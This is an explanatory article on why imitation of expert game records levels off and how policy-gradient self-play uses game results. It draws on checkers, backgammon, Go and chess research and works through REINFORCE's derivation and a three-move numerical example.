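# Policy-Gradient Self-Play as a Way Past the Limit of Expert Game Data

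## Background: expert records, self-play and the two ways to train a policy

Policy-gradient self-play trains a game-playing program without further help from people. The program plays many games against itself or its earlier versions. A training procedure then makes the moves from won games more likely and those from lost games less likely. Researchers often turn to this method when the simpler method of copying strong players' recorded moves no longer makes the program stronger.

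Copying expert moves is a sensible way to start training a policy, because strong players have left large collections of recorded games and a program can learn a great deal from them with modest resources. But the collections are finite and contain the players' mistakes. Copying also trains the program to match a person's moves rather than to win.

### Positions, policies and search

A position is the state of a game at one moment. In chess it consists of where the pieces stand, whose turn it is, and a few details such as which side may still castle. A policy is a function that assigns a probability to each legal move in a position. At the start of a chess game, a policy learned from master games would put most of its probability on advancing a central pawn and very little on advancing a pawn at the edge. The policies discussed here are neural networks, which are functions with many parameters,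 or numbers whose values are learned from examples.

Chess and Go are two-player zero-sum games, meaning one side's gain is the other's loss, so a win can count as +1 and a loss as −1. They are also games of perfect information, since both players see the whole board. Poker and Stratego are games of imperfect information, because each player hides cards or the identity of pieces from the other.

Much of the early evidence comes from Go. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19×19 grid, remove any group of enemy stones they completely surround, and try to control more of the board than the opponent. *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go* (Clark and Storkey, 2014) gave two common explanations for why Go was so hard for computers. A player usually has hundreds of legal moves, compared with perhaps fifty in chess. Counting stones is also a poor way to judge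 who is ahead, whereas adding up the pieces in chess gives a fair idea.

Most game programs use tree search, or looking ahead through possible continuations, to choose their moves. The program lists its own moves, then the opponent's replies to each, and so on for a few turns, and scores every position at the end of these lines. Because the opponent won't help it reach the position with the best score, the program works backwards from the scores, assuming that the opponent will always pick the reply that is worst for the program. It then plays the move that leads to the best score under that assumption.

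No program can follow every line to the end of a game of Go. According to course notes on the University of Alberta's *AlphaGo* page, a game lasts about 150 moves with about 250 choices at each, which gives roughly 10<sup>360</sup> continuations. So the search has to stop early and estimate who is winning. A value network is a neural network that makes this estimate by predicting the outcome of the game from a given position. A policy ranks the moves available in one position, whereas a value network can also compare positions from different lines of play.

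Before good value networks existed for Go, programs relied on Monte Carlo tree search. The program plays the game out from a position many times, with moves chosen at random or with little computation, counts how often each side wins, and searches the promising branches more. By 2014 this had brought programs to the level of very strong amateurs, still short of professionals.

Researchers often compare players using Elo, a rating scale on which the difference between two ratings predicts how often the stronger player wins. If the gap is *d* points, the stronger player's expected score is 1/(1 + 10<sup>−*d*/400</sup>). The stronger player is expected to win about three games in four with a gap of 200 points, and about ten in eleven with a gap of 400.

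### Learning from experts and learning from results

Imitation learning starts from expert data, which consists of recorded positions, each paired with the move that a strong player chose. The network takes a position as input and outputs move probabilities, and training adjusts its parameters to raise the probability of the expert's move. The result is a supervised policy. The usual measure of its quality is accuracy, the share of positions not used in training for which its most probable move matches the expert's.

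Reinforcement learning replaces the expert's answer with a reward. In a board game, the natural reward is the result, which arrives only at the end. If a program loses a game of Go after 150 moves, the result doesn't show whether the mistake came at move 12 or move 120, or whether most of the moves were fine. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes this as the temporal credit assignment problem. It is the main reason learning from results takes so many games.

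The two methods therefore differ partly in the information they learn from. An expert record shows which move a person chose in each position. Self-play gives only one result per game, but that result bears directly on winning, and the number of games is limited only by computing power. Self-play also provides an opponent that improves along with the learner.

A policy-gradient method uses the results of self-play games to change the probabilities of moves directly. Alternatively, a program can use the results to learn to predict the outcome from each position, then play whichever move leads to the best predicted outcome. Most of the early successes of self-play used the second method.

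### Checkers and backgammon

*Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, published by Arthur Samuel of IBM in 1959, describes a program that learned by self-play decades before deep learning. The program looked a few moves ahead and scored the resulting positions with a weighted sum of features, such as the number of pieces on each side. To find good weights, it played against itself as two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha adjusted its weights during play. When looking ahead gave a different score from the one it had assigned one move earlier, it treated the earlier score as wrong and corrected the weights responsible. Beta's weights stayed fixed during a game. If Alpha won, Beta took over Alpha's weights, so the opponent grew stronger too. If Alpha lost too often, usually three times, the program made a drastic change to Alpha's weights so that it would not stay stuck.

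After 8 to 10 hours of machine time, Samuel's program could play better checkers than he could. Samuel had recorded games between masters, but in this work he used them to test the program and deliberately withheld the fact that the recorded moves were probably good.

Eight years later, in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, Samuel tried having the program copy master players. He used about 250,000 positions from master play and adjusted the program to rank the master's move above the alternatives. This was far faster than learning by playing, because the program could study 300 to 600 moves a minute, compared with about one a minute during a game.

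Learning from the masters' recorded moves also levelled off. Samuel measured agreement with the masters on a scale where 1 means that the program always ranked the recorded move above every other. With the old weighted sum, agreement stopped at 0.26 after about 50,000 moves. With a new scoring method that accounted for interactions between features, it stopped at 0.48 after about 175,000. Both methods learned from the same moves, so the lower plateau must have come from the weighted sum rather than the records. Learning from play had hit a plateau too, which Samuel blamed on the hand-made list of features. The program remained weaker than the best human players. In a 1965 match, the world champion, W. F. Hellman, won all four games played by mail and drew one hurried game across the board.

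Backgammon allowed a more direct comparison because Gerald Tesauro built strong programs both ways. Neurogammon, which learned from expert data, won all five of its matches at the first Computer Olympiad. Tesauro (1989) reported in *Neurogammon Wins Computer Olympiad* that this made it the first learning program to win a tournament.

Tesauro's *Connectionist Learning of Expert Preferences by Comparison Training* describes a network trained this way on 400 games in which Tesauro played both sides. For each roll of the dice, the network compared the position Tesauro had chosen with one he had passed over, and learned to prefer the chosen one. The resulting system won 64% of its games against Gammontool, a commercial program, but only 42% against Tesauro. This would be expected if the expert's skill limits the network's, but having only 400 games and a very simple network could explain the shortfall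 just as well.

TD-Gammon learned from games against itself instead of expert examples. Its network estimated each side's chances from a position, and the program chose the moves with the best estimates for both sides. After every move, training shifted the earlier estimates towards the new one, and at the end of the game, towards the actual result. This is temporal difference learning, the "TD" in the name. The network started with random parameters, and its first games could run to thousands of moves, compared with 50 or 60 for competent players.

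In an early experiment described in *Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning*, Tesauro trained networks both ways, with the same plain description of the board as input. The best self-play network won 66.2% of its games against Gammontool, and the best expert-trained network won 59.4%. The self-play network also won 55% of the 10,000 games between the two, and it matched Neurogammon, which had the advantage of hand-designed features.

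However, the expert set held just over 15,000 positions, while the largest self-play network trained on 200,000 games, or roughly ten million positions. The experiment therefore shows that self-play can make up for less guidance with more data, but not that a self-played position is more useful for training than one from the expert set. Tesauro made much the same point when he noted that such a system is not limited by the supply of labelled data or by errors in the labels.

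The full TD-Gammon added Neurogammon's hand-designed features and, in later versions, a short search. By the mid-1990s it had finished a 40-game session only one point behind Bill Robertie, a former world champion. It also changed how people played. For some thirty years, experts had answered certain opening rolls by "slotting", a risky advance of a single checker, and a program trained to copy the experts of 1990 would have learned to do the same. TD-Gammon's analysis favoured splitting the two rearmost checkers instead. A few leading players tried this in tournaments, and slotting soon almost disappeared from tournament play.

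Tesauro cautioned that the result might not extend to games without dice. Dice push a backgammon program into varied positions however it plays. Without them, as in Go, a program playing itself might keep visiting the same narrow set of positions and settle on a terrible strategy that happens to work against its own play.

### Predicting moves in Go

For a long time, Go programmers used expert records more than self-play. The early move predictors matched strong players' choices in about 25% to 41% of positions, but they played weakly. Deep neural networks, which process the board through many layers, changed this at the end of 2014.

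Clark and Storkey trained eight-layer networks on two collections, one of 81,000 professional games and one of 86,000 games by high-ranked players on KGS, an online Go server. The networks reached 41.1% accuracy on the first and 44.4% on the second. Without looking ahead, they won 85% to 91% of their games against GNU Go, an established program that did not use Monte Carlo search, and 12% to 14% against Fuego, which did.

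A network that predicts expert moves well can still play badly, so even a win against GNU Go was not assured. If half of the network's moves are expert moves and the other half are blunders, it will lose. Once either side plays an odd move, the game also enters positions that are rare in expert records, where the network has had little training.

In *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Maddison, Huang and colleagues (2014) used 29.4 million positions from 160,000 KGS games. Their twelve-layer network correctly predicted 55% of moves, about the same share as a co-author with an amateur rank of 6 dan predicted on positions from the same data. Among the networks they tested, those that predicted moves more accurately also played better. A small three-layer network with 37.5% accuracy won 3% of its games against GNU Go, a larger one with 48% accuracy won 62%, and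 the twelve-layer network won 97%. But the twelve-layer network won only 11% of its games against Pachi, a Monte Carlo program, when Pachi ran 100,000 playouts per move.

Most of the KGS games were by weaker dan players, so a network trained on all of them would mainly learn to imitate those players. Training only on the strongest players' games would leave far less data. Maddison and colleagues kept all the games but added an input giving the rank of the player whose move the network was predicting. They could then choose the rank when the network played. Raising it from 1 dan to 9 dan increased the network's win rate against a fixed opponent from 49% to 68%, without any new training games.

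Both groups saw room for larger networks and suggested combining their networks with tree search. Clark and Storkey also mentioned reinforcement learning as a possible next step, and DeepMind soon used it in AlphaGo.

A supervised policy trained this way is likely to stop improving sooner or later, and there are then broadly three things to try. One is to find more expert games, if any exist that are good enough to help. Another is to get more out of the games already in hand, as Samuel did with a better scoring method and Maddison and colleagues did with the rank input. The third is to have the policy produce its own games, which removes the dependence on records but requires a fast simulator, a clear result at the end of each game and a lot of computation. Which of these is worth trying depends on why the policy stopped improving.

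## Why a policy trained on expert games stops improving, and how to find the cause

A supervised policy's accuracy and win rate can level off for several reasons. The expert games may include too few positions, or the network may be too small to learn all that the games contain. Training may have made the policy better at predicting moves without making it much better at winning. The policy may already play as well as the players it copies. Or its mistakes may lead to positions that those players never reached, so it was never trained on them.

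Self-play is not the right fix for every cause of a plateau. It does little for a network that is too small, and it takes more resources than collecting expert games when those are easy to get.

### Too few positions or too small a network

When there is too little training data, the policy's accuracy on its training positions rises above its accuracy on test positions, which it never trained on. This is called overfitting. It happens because a large network can partly memorise its training set, and what it memorises doesn't help in new games. If the network is too small, the two accuracies stay close together and both stop rising, because the network can't fit even its training positions.

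Clark and Storkey's KGS network was 45.2% accurate on its training positions and 44.4% on test positions. The small gap meant that it had memorised very little, so the obvious next step was to try a larger network. Maddison and colleagues trained one, and it was more accurate.

The two limits depend on each other, which makes them easy to confuse. *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion* (2025) tested a plain chess network that predicts only the next move. Adding layers stopped helping beyond two layers with 10,000 games and beyond four with 100,000. A researcher with only the smaller collection might have concluded that imitation could not improve the network further. The paper also trained a model to predict how the game would continue over the next few moves. This model kept improving with size on both collections, so the games held more usable information than next-move prediction extracted.

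A more direct test is to change the amount of data and keep everything else the same. *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models* (2026) did this with image-generating models that solve chess puzzles. One model solved 5.9% of test puzzles after training on 160,000 examples, 14.6% after 400,000 and 30.4% after a million. The gains weren't slowing at the largest size, which suggests that data was the limit. With a different training recipe, using three million puzzles instead of one million raised accuracy from 39.7% to 56.7%.

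### AlphaGo's supervised policy

DeepMind's AlphaGo is a useful case because *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang et al.) reports both accuracy and playing strength for networks of several sizes.

Their data set held 29.4 million positions from 160,000 games by KGS players ranked 6 to 9 dan. They set aside one million positions for testing and trained on the other 28.4 million. Rotating or mirroring a Go board doesn't change what the position means, so they included all eight symmetric versions of each position. Training took three weeks on 50 graphics processors. It ran for 340 million steps of 16 positions each, or about 5.4 billion positions in all, which used each training position roughly 190 times and each symmetric version about 24 times.

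Such heavy reuse gives a network many chances to memorise the data. *Scaling Laws for Pre-training Agents and World Models* (Pearce, Rashid et al., 2024) cites a finding from language models that up to four passes over the data are nearly as good as fresh data. The figure may well be different for Go, but 24 passes is six times as many.

The networks differed in their number of filters, the pattern detectors in each layer. Silver and colleagues used 192 filters in the version that played matches and tested the others against it. All the policies in this comparison chose their moves without search.

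| Filters per layer | Test accuracy | Training accuracy | Gap (points) | Win rate against the match policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 54.6% | 57.0% | 2.4 | 36% |
| 192 | 55.4% | 58.0% | 2.6 | 50% |
| 256 | 55.9% | 59.1% | 3.2 | 67% |

The gap between training and test accuracy widens as the network grows, so the larger networks were memorising more. But test accuracy also rose, and the win rate rose a great deal. If the networks had learned all they could from the data, test accuracy should have stalled or fallen while training accuracy kept climbing. The figures show no clear sign of this, though they cover only three network sizes. A run on half the games would have been more informative, but the paper doesn't include one.

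The larger network was also less useful in the complete program than these win rates suggest. It took 7.1 milliseconds to evaluate a position, compared with 4.8 for the match version, so a search with a fixed time limit could examine fewer positions. With search, its win rate dropped from 67% to 55%.

Silver and colleagues say DeepMind used reinforcement learning because it adjusts the policy "towards the correct goal of winning games". Klein (2022), in *Neural Networks for Chess*, suggests a shortage of data instead, guessing that there may have been no more than 30 million expert positions available. But DeepMind had at least one other source of human games, since it trained a smaller, faster policy on 8 million positions from the Tygem server. The shortage was more serious for the value network, which memorised the results of the human games, than for the policy.

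### Predicting moves and winning games

Imitation learning adjusts the policy π to maximise the sum of log π(*a*|*s*) over the recorded positions, where *s* is a position and *a* is the expert's move. Every position has equal weight in this sum, so a choice between two equally good opening moves counts as much as the one capture that decides the game. A policy can therefore get better at predicting expert moves in positions that barely affect the result and still lose games through rare blunders.

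Three of AlphaGo's networks had almost the same test accuracy, at 55.7%, 55.8% and 55.9%, but won 32%, 42% and 67% of their games against the match policy. The weakest received only the stones on the board and how recently each had been played. The next also received each group's liberties, the empty points beside it that keep it from capture. The strongest had more filters and received further inputs about captures and ladders, which are long forced chases. The two weaker networks nearly matched its accuracy by averaging their predictions over the eight symmetric versions of each position. They may still have misjudged captures in the few positions where a capture decided the game, which would explain their lower win rates.

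Accuracy predicts playing strength better when the networks have more similar designs. Silver and colleagues tracked policies during training and found that small gains in accuracy brought large gains in strength.

Test accuracy may be least trustworthy when expert data are scarce and training has to reuse them many times. According to Pearce and colleagues, the studies that reported only a weak link between prediction error and actual play used fixed data sets, where overfitting can interfere. When Pearce and colleagues reanalysed results from video games in which each training example appeared only once, they found a correlation of −0.94 or stronger between the two in every game.

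Predicting human moves is the right objective for some purposes. *Chessformer* (2026) describes Maia-3, a chess model that predicts what a human player of a given rating will do, for uses such as teaching. Its developers want it to reproduce natural mistakes. To score perfectly on their test, the model would have to blunder whenever the human did, which is not how to win the most games.

The training target matters even when the teacher plays well. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) compared chess networks trained on data from the same million games. One learned to copy the best move in each position, and another learned to predict how good each move was. The copying network was 492 Elo points weaker, with an expected score of about 6% against the other. Part of the gap arose because each position supplies one best move but many move values, so the copying network had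 fewer training examples. With equal numbers of examples, the gap was still 252 points. The best move alone gives a network no information about whether the alternatives were nearly as good or lost at once.

### The experts' own level

A policy that copied one expert perfectly would play exactly as well as that expert. In *Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning in Single-Agent Games*, Tuyls, Madeka and colleagues (2023) tested how closely larger networks and more data approach this limit. For each of eight Atari games, they trained an expert program by reinforcement learning, recorded about a billion examples of its play, and trained networks with between a thousand and five million parameters to copy it.

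Prediction error fell smoothly with more computation, provided that it was divided sensibly between a larger network and more data. Scores rose with computation too. In seven of the eight games, the best copies reached the expert's average score, and the trend levelled off there. Where the expert was superhuman, as in Breakout, the copies stopped improving at a superhuman level.

In NetHack, a long dungeon game with randomly generated levels, researchers trained networks on games played by AutoAscend, an expert program with hand-written rules. They could run it to produce as much data as they liked, and they trained on up to 55 billion examples. Their best network scored 7,784 with one standard character, well above the previous best of 4,504 for a network trained only on recorded play, but AutoAscend averaged 17,274. The trend suggested that scores would level off well below the expert's.

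A policy may stop improving because its input lacks information the expert uses. AutoAscend tracks events from much earlier in the game and relies heavily on its inventory, which earlier researchers had often left out of the network's input. Prediction improved when Tuyls and colleagues included the inventory, and it kept improving as they extended the network's record of past steps to about 4,000. A policy that stalls below its expert may therefore need better inputs rather than more games. These experiments all used single-player games, so they don't show how a policy that copies an expert would fare against an opponent looking for its weaknesses.

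Because human game records come from many players rather than one expert, a policy trained on them can become stronger than any of those players. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained one chess model on games from the website Lichess by players rated up to 1000, and another on games by players rated up to 1300. Both models reached a rating of around 1500, higher than any player in their training data.

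They did this only at low temperature. Temperature controls how strongly a model favours its most probable moves. At temperature τ, a program usually raises each move's probability to the power 1/τ, then rescales the results to add up to 1. If two moves have probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3, a temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged, while a temperature of 0.25 makes the first move sixteen times as likely as the second, raising its probability to about 94%. At temperatures near zero, the model almost always plays its most probable move.

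Always picking the policy's most probable move amounts to a majority vote among the players. Suppose three players each find the best move in two of three positions and blunder in the other, and no two blunder in the same position. A policy that copies the group perfectly gives the best move a probability of 2/3 in every position. If it samples from its probabilities, it averages two out of three right, the same as each player. If it always picks the most probable move, it gets all three right.

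Zhang and colleagues proved that a model that perfectly imitates a group of players can't outperform the best of them without lowering the temperature, because its expected result is the average of theirs. In their chess experiments, lowering the temperature to almost zero raised the estimated chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per move, but the benefit came mainly from a few positions, and in some it exceeded 5 points. This is what we would expect if weak players play reasonably until they blunder, and blunder in different positions. *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models* reports a similar effect in Go, where majority voting raised agreement with a strong program from 20.9% to 27.9%.

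The vote fails when players make the same mistake. In the small example, if two of the three players make the same wrong move in a position, they outvote the player who had it right. If all three make it, the best move never appears in the data. Backgammon experts shared such a mistake when they slotted their opening rolls, and no vote among them would have corrected it.

The chess results also show this limit. A third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, didn't surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because these players' moves varied less. Random errors may account for the difference between a 1000-rated player and a 1500-rated one, but they don't fully account for the difference between 1500 and 2000. Zhang and colleagues measured the variety of moves in common positions and found that it fell as the rating limit rose.

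The vote can still be right when experts make many mistakes, as long as those mistakes are scattered. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model on statements from 100 simulated experts, each of whom had only 20% of the facts right. The model answered more than 80% of questions correctly, because the wrong answers varied so much that the right one usually had the most support. The paper notes that real people often share misconceptions. A model can still do better than its sources if people mostly contribute on subjects they know well, but chess players can't choose in this way because they have to move in every position that comes up.

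The experts' level is therefore only a rough limit on the policy's strength. Lowering the temperature requires no further training and may make a policy stronger than the players it copied, especially if they were weak and varied. It won't add good moves that those players consistently missed.

### Positions the experts never reached

Test accuracy measures how well a policy performs in positions from expert games. When the policy plays a game itself, its own moves determine which positions come next, and an unusual move can lead to positions that the expert games don't contain. Researchers call this mismatch distribution shift.

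Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate a theorem of Ross and Bagnell that bounds how much worse a policy can do than the expert it imitates. If the policy disagrees with the expert with probability *ε* in positions from the expert's own games, and each of *T* moves receives a penalty between 0 and 1, the policy's total penalty can exceed the expert's by as much as *T*<sup>2</sup>*ε*. If the errors were independent and never led to new positions, the excess would be at most *Tε*.

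*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) offers a simple explanation for the square. The first error comes at move *t* with probability *ε*(1 − *ε*)<sup>*t*−1</sup>. In the worst case, the policy never recovers and errs on every remaining move. With *ε* at one in a thousand, a player would average 2.8 errors over 75 moves and 10.8 over 150. The average nearly quadruples because doubling the length makes a first error about twice as likely and leaves about twice as many moves after it.

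Some problems are as bad as the bound allows, but the bound is too loose to be useful for Go. AlphaGo's supervised policy disagreed with the human player in 43% of test positions. Over 75 moves, the formula then allows an extra cost of about 2,400, even though the largest possible cost is 75. Many of those disagreements must have been harmless, because Go positions often have several good moves.

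Ross and colleagues showed that the policy does better if it trains on positions from its own play. If a single mistake lowers the expected score by at most *u* when the expert takes over afterwards, the policy's expected score is at most *uTε* below the expert's. This gap grows in proportion to the length of the game as long as *u* stays small. Their method, DAgger, lets the current policy play, asks the expert what to do in the positions that result, adds the answers to the data, and trains again. This requires an expert who can answer questions about new positions. The players in an old collection of Go games can't do that, although a strong program could stand in for them.

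Later work has made the picture more favourable to ordinary imitation. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* proves that asking the expert doesn't improve on copying records in the worst case. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, went further for tasks whose total reward is bounded, as it is in a game that ends in one win or loss. If the expert always plays the same move in the same position, then with probability at least 1 − *δ* the policy's expected reward falls short of the expert's by no more than

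8*R* log(2|Π|/*δ*)/*n*.

Here *R* is the range of the total reward, |Π| is the number of policies that training can choose from, and *n* is the number of expert games. The length of the game doesn't appear, though it can still matter indirectly if the policy needs separate parameters for each move. Game networks normally use the same parameters for every move.

The proof avoids the squared dependence on game length by counting games with at least one disagreement instead of individual disagreements. A game played by the policy and one played by the expert are identical until the first different move. The chance of a disagreement somewhere in the game is therefore the same whichever one plays, so there is no extra penalty for unfamiliar positions. For experts who vary their moves, the shortfall may shrink only with the square root of *n*, but it still doesn't depend explicitly on game length.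 In Foster and colleagues' tests on an Atari game and a simulated walking robot, the copies did no worse on longer tasks.

This result assumes that the network can represent the expert's policy. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) proves that when it can't, training with the same objective again gives results that get worse with length. A network that is too small may therefore also suffer from distribution shift.

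It also matters whether the goal is to match the experts as they played or as they would have played without slips. In *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied an expert whose intended move is replaced by a random one with probability *η*. The number of games needed to match the error-free expert from records alone can grow as fast as (1 − *η*)<sup>−*T*</sup>, where *T* is the number of moves in a game. This is one divided by the share of games without a slip. If players slip on 5% of their moves, about 2% of 75-move games have no slips, compared with about 0.05% of 150-move games. If the learner can ask the same error-prone expert about positions from its own play, the number needed grows only as a power of *T*.

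This is compatible with the success of low temperature, which is supposed to remove exactly these slips, because Zhang and colleagues assumed unlimited data covering every position. In real chess, most positions after about move 15 are unique, so the data records only one player's move in each. A vote among players' moves then depends on the network treating similar positions alike. That seems to have worked well enough for Zhang and colleagues' two weaker groups of players, but Sriraman and colleagues' result means we can't rely on it in general.

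Board games offer a set of separate moves, but steering a car means choosing an angle from a continuous range. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that errors can then grow exponentially with the length of the task, however long the expert's demonstrations are. Distribution shift is therefore more likely to be the cause in driving than in Go, where it should be tested for before it is assumed. Self-play reduces the problem in both, because the policy trains on positions that its own moves produce.

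### Checks, in order

These checks start with the causes that are easiest to fix. They rely on a test set of whole games, because neighbouring positions in a game are nearly identical, and splitting a game between the training and test sets would let the policy score well by memorising.

1. Retrain the same network on a quarter of the games, then on half, and compare both with the full set. If test accuracy is still rising by a similar amount with each doubling, more expert games will probably help. If the last doubling added almost nothing, more games of the same kind probably won't help this network.

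2. Enlarge the network and train it on all the games until its test accuracy peaks. Stopping too early is a common trap, because a larger network may need more training before it overtakes a smaller one. If test accuracy rises, the old network was too small, and the first check is worth repeating with the new one. If only training accuracy rises, the data are the limit. If neither rises, the input may lack something that the experts could see or remember.

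3. Play saved versions of the policy against a fixed opponent and compare their win rates with their test accuracies. With 400 games per version, chance alone can easily shift a win rate by five points, so small differences mean little. If accuracy keeps rising while the win rate stays flat, the objective is the likely problem. It is worth running these games at low temperature too, from varied openings so that the games aren't all the same. A clear gain means that the experts' scattered mistakes were holding the policy back.

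4. Compare the policy's rating with the ratings of the players in its data. If it is at or above their level even at low temperature, more games by the same players are unlikely to take it much further. If it is well below them despite good accuracy, have a strong program grade its moves in positions from expert games and in positions from its own games, matched by stage of the game. A much higher rate of blunders in its own positions points to distribution shift, and the policy then needs practice in the positions it actually reaches.

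## How the policy gradient turns wins and losses into a training signal

No expert has labelled the positions that come up in self-play, so a policy-gradient method has to learn from game results alone. The simplest version, REINFORCE, is nearly the same calculation as imitation learning. It is also very noisy, and most later refinements either reduce the noise or make training safer despite it.

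### From the expected outcome to an update

Let θ stand for the policy's parameters, and let π<sub>θ</sub>(*a*|*s*) be the probability that the policy gives to move *a* in position *s*. Suppose it plays an opponent whose parameters stay fixed. A game, written τ, contains the positions *s*<sub>1</sub>, …, *s*<sub>*T*</sub> in which the policy had to move and the moves *a*<sub>1</sub>, …, *a*<sub>*T*</sub> that it chose. The outcome *z* is +1 if the policy won and −1 if it lost. Training should raise the expected outcome, which is the average of *z* over all possible games, weighted by the probability *p*<sub>θ</sub>(τ) of each:

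*J*(θ) = Σ<sub>τ</sub> *p*<sub>θ</sub>(τ) *z*(τ).

The gradient ∇*J* lists how fast *J* rises as each parameter increases. A small step along it makes the policy win more often. The outcome of a finished game doesn't depend on θ, so the gradient is Σ<sub>τ</sub> *z*(τ) ∇*p*<sub>θ</sub>(τ). Go has too many possible games for any computer to calculate this sum. A sample of games can't estimate it in this form either, because sampling estimates an average weighted by probability, and the terms here aren't weighted by *p*<sub>θ</sub>(τ).

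The log-derivative step puts the weights back. The derivative of log *p* is ∇*p*/*p*, so ∇*p* equals *p* ∇log *p*. Substituting this gives

∇*J*(θ) = Σ<sub>τ</sub> *p*<sub>θ</sub>(τ) *z*(τ) ∇log *p*<sub>θ</sub>(τ) = E[*z* ∇log *p*<sub>θ</sub>(τ)],

where E means the average over games that the policy actually plays. The probability of a game is the product of the policy's move probabilities and the opponent's. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the opponent's terms then drop out because they don't depend on θ. What remains is

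∇*J*(θ) = E[*z* Σ<sub>*t*</sub> ∇log π<sub>θ</sub>(*a*<sub>*t*</sub>|*s*<sub>*t*</sub>)].

The training program plays a batch of games and computes, for each of the policy's moves, which change in the parameters would make that move more likely. It adjusts the parameters in that direction if the policy won the game and in the opposite direction if it lost. This method doesn't need a model of the opponent and can treat the rules of the game as a black box.

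Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, named the method and proved that its average update follows the gradient of the expected reward. The proof applies to settings like board games, where a single reward arrives after a long series of decisions.

In self-play, the training program treats the other side as a fixed opponent when it computes the update. Otherwise, training could not improve the network's overall average outcome, because a network that plays both sides of every game wins exactly as often as it loses, whatever its parameters are. The program can still learn from both sides of a game, with weight +1 on the winner's moves and −1 on the loser's.

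The resemblance to imitation learning is clearest with the two updates next to each other:

- imitation: Δθ ∝ ∇log π<sub>θ</sub>(expert's move|*s*)
- policy gradient: Δθ ∝ *z* ∇log π<sub>θ</sub>(policy's own move|*s*)

Silver and colleagues trained AlphaGo's policy network with these two kinds of update, one after the other. Switching between them also takes little change to the code. According to *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), REINFORCE minimises −log π(*a*|*s*) multiplied by the reward that followed, and without the reward factor this is the usual imitation loss.

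The policy gradient trains the policy to imitate its own moves from won games, as if an expert had played them, and to avoid its moves from lost games. This signal is often wrong for individual moves, since blunders in won games become more likely and good moves in lost games become less likely. The method still works because, over enough games, good moves turn up in won games more often than bad ones do.

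### One position worked through

Suppose a policy has learned from expert games and reaches a position with three reasonable moves. It plays A with probability 0.6, B with 0.3 and C with 0.1, as the experts did. But the experts misjudged this position. If the policy plays the rest of the game as it does now, A wins 45% of the time, B 55% and C 50%.

The network outputs a number for each move, called a logit, and converts the logits into these probabilities with the softmax function, π(*a*) = exp(θ<sub>*a*</sub>)/Σ<sub>*b*</sub> exp(θ<sub>*b*</sub>). Raising one logit makes its move more likely and the others less likely. To keep the example simple, we treat the three logits as the parameters.

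*Small steps no more* (2025) gives the gradient of log π for this function. With a step size of 1, a game with outcome *z* changes the logit of the move played by (1 − π) × *z* and every other logit by −π × *z*, where π is each move's probability. If the policy plays A and loses, A's logit falls by 0.4, B's rises by 0.3 and C's rises by 0.1. A win would have the opposite effect.

Averaging over all three moves and both results gives the expected change in a move's logit, which is the move's probability multiplied by the difference between its average reward and the policy's average reward. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020) start their analysis from this formula in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*. A win chance of 45% means an average reward of 0.45 − 0.55 = −0.1. The policy's average reward in this position is 0.6 × (−0.1) + 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0 = −0.03.

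| Move | Probability | Win chance | Average reward | Reward minus the mean | Expected change in logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 45% | −0.1 | −0.07 | −0.042 |
| B | 0.3 | 55% | +0.1 | +0.13 | +0.039 |
| C | 0.1 | 50% | 0 | +0.03 | +0.003 |

One step of this size changes the probabilities to about 0.583, 0.316 and 0.102. After eight steps A and B are almost equally likely, and after the ninth B is the most likely. C also gains a little, because breaking even is still better than the policy's average result.

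More imitation would not have produced this change. If the experts choose A 60% of the time and the policy does too, the imitation updates cancel out on average, leaving the policy unchanged. The policy gradient moves probability to B without anyone labelling B as the right move. Self-play can therefore correct a mistake that most of the experts share, provided the policy still sometimes tries the better move.

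### How much one result is worth

The expected changes in the table are small compared with the noise. A single game in which the policy plays A moves A's logit up or down by 0.4, about ten times the size of the average change, −0.042. The policy wins 45% of those games, and the update then favours the wrong move.

Expert records give much more guidance per game than self-play does. DeepMind's KGS games averaged about 184 labelled moves each, whereas all the moves in a self-play game share one result, which supplies at most one bit of information. Williams observed that the version of REINFORCE with a single reward at the end was especially slow because it spreads credit or blame evenly over every earlier step.

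Telling a move that wins 51% of the time from one that wins 50% takes roughly 20,000 games for each move, if the gap has to be two standard errors wide. Over *n* games, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of 0.5/√*n*, and the difference between two such win rates has a standard error of about 0.71/√*n*, which is half a percentage point when *n* is 20,000. The comparison takes 40,000 games in total, a quarter as many as in DeepMind's KGS collection. The number of games needed is inversely proportional to the square of the gap, so A and B, which are ten points apart, need only about 200 games each.

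Past the opening, a position in Go almost never comes up 40,000 times, but training doesn't have to settle each comparison separately. The network uses the same parameters in every position, so what it learns about a capture in one game affects similar captures elsewhere. Many small updates also add up in the right direction, even though no single update is reliable. Self-play can therefore find large mistakes fairly quickly, but, as the calculation suggests, it needs a great many games to sort out moves that are nearly equal.

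The method is also practical because games can be simulated very quickly. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained a policy for Generals.io, an online strategy game in which each player tries to capture the other's hidden base. Their simulator can run more than 40 million turns a second on one graphics processor. A self-play game lasts about 730 turns, so that would be over 50,000 games a second, excluding the much longer time the network takes to choose the moves.

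### Baselines

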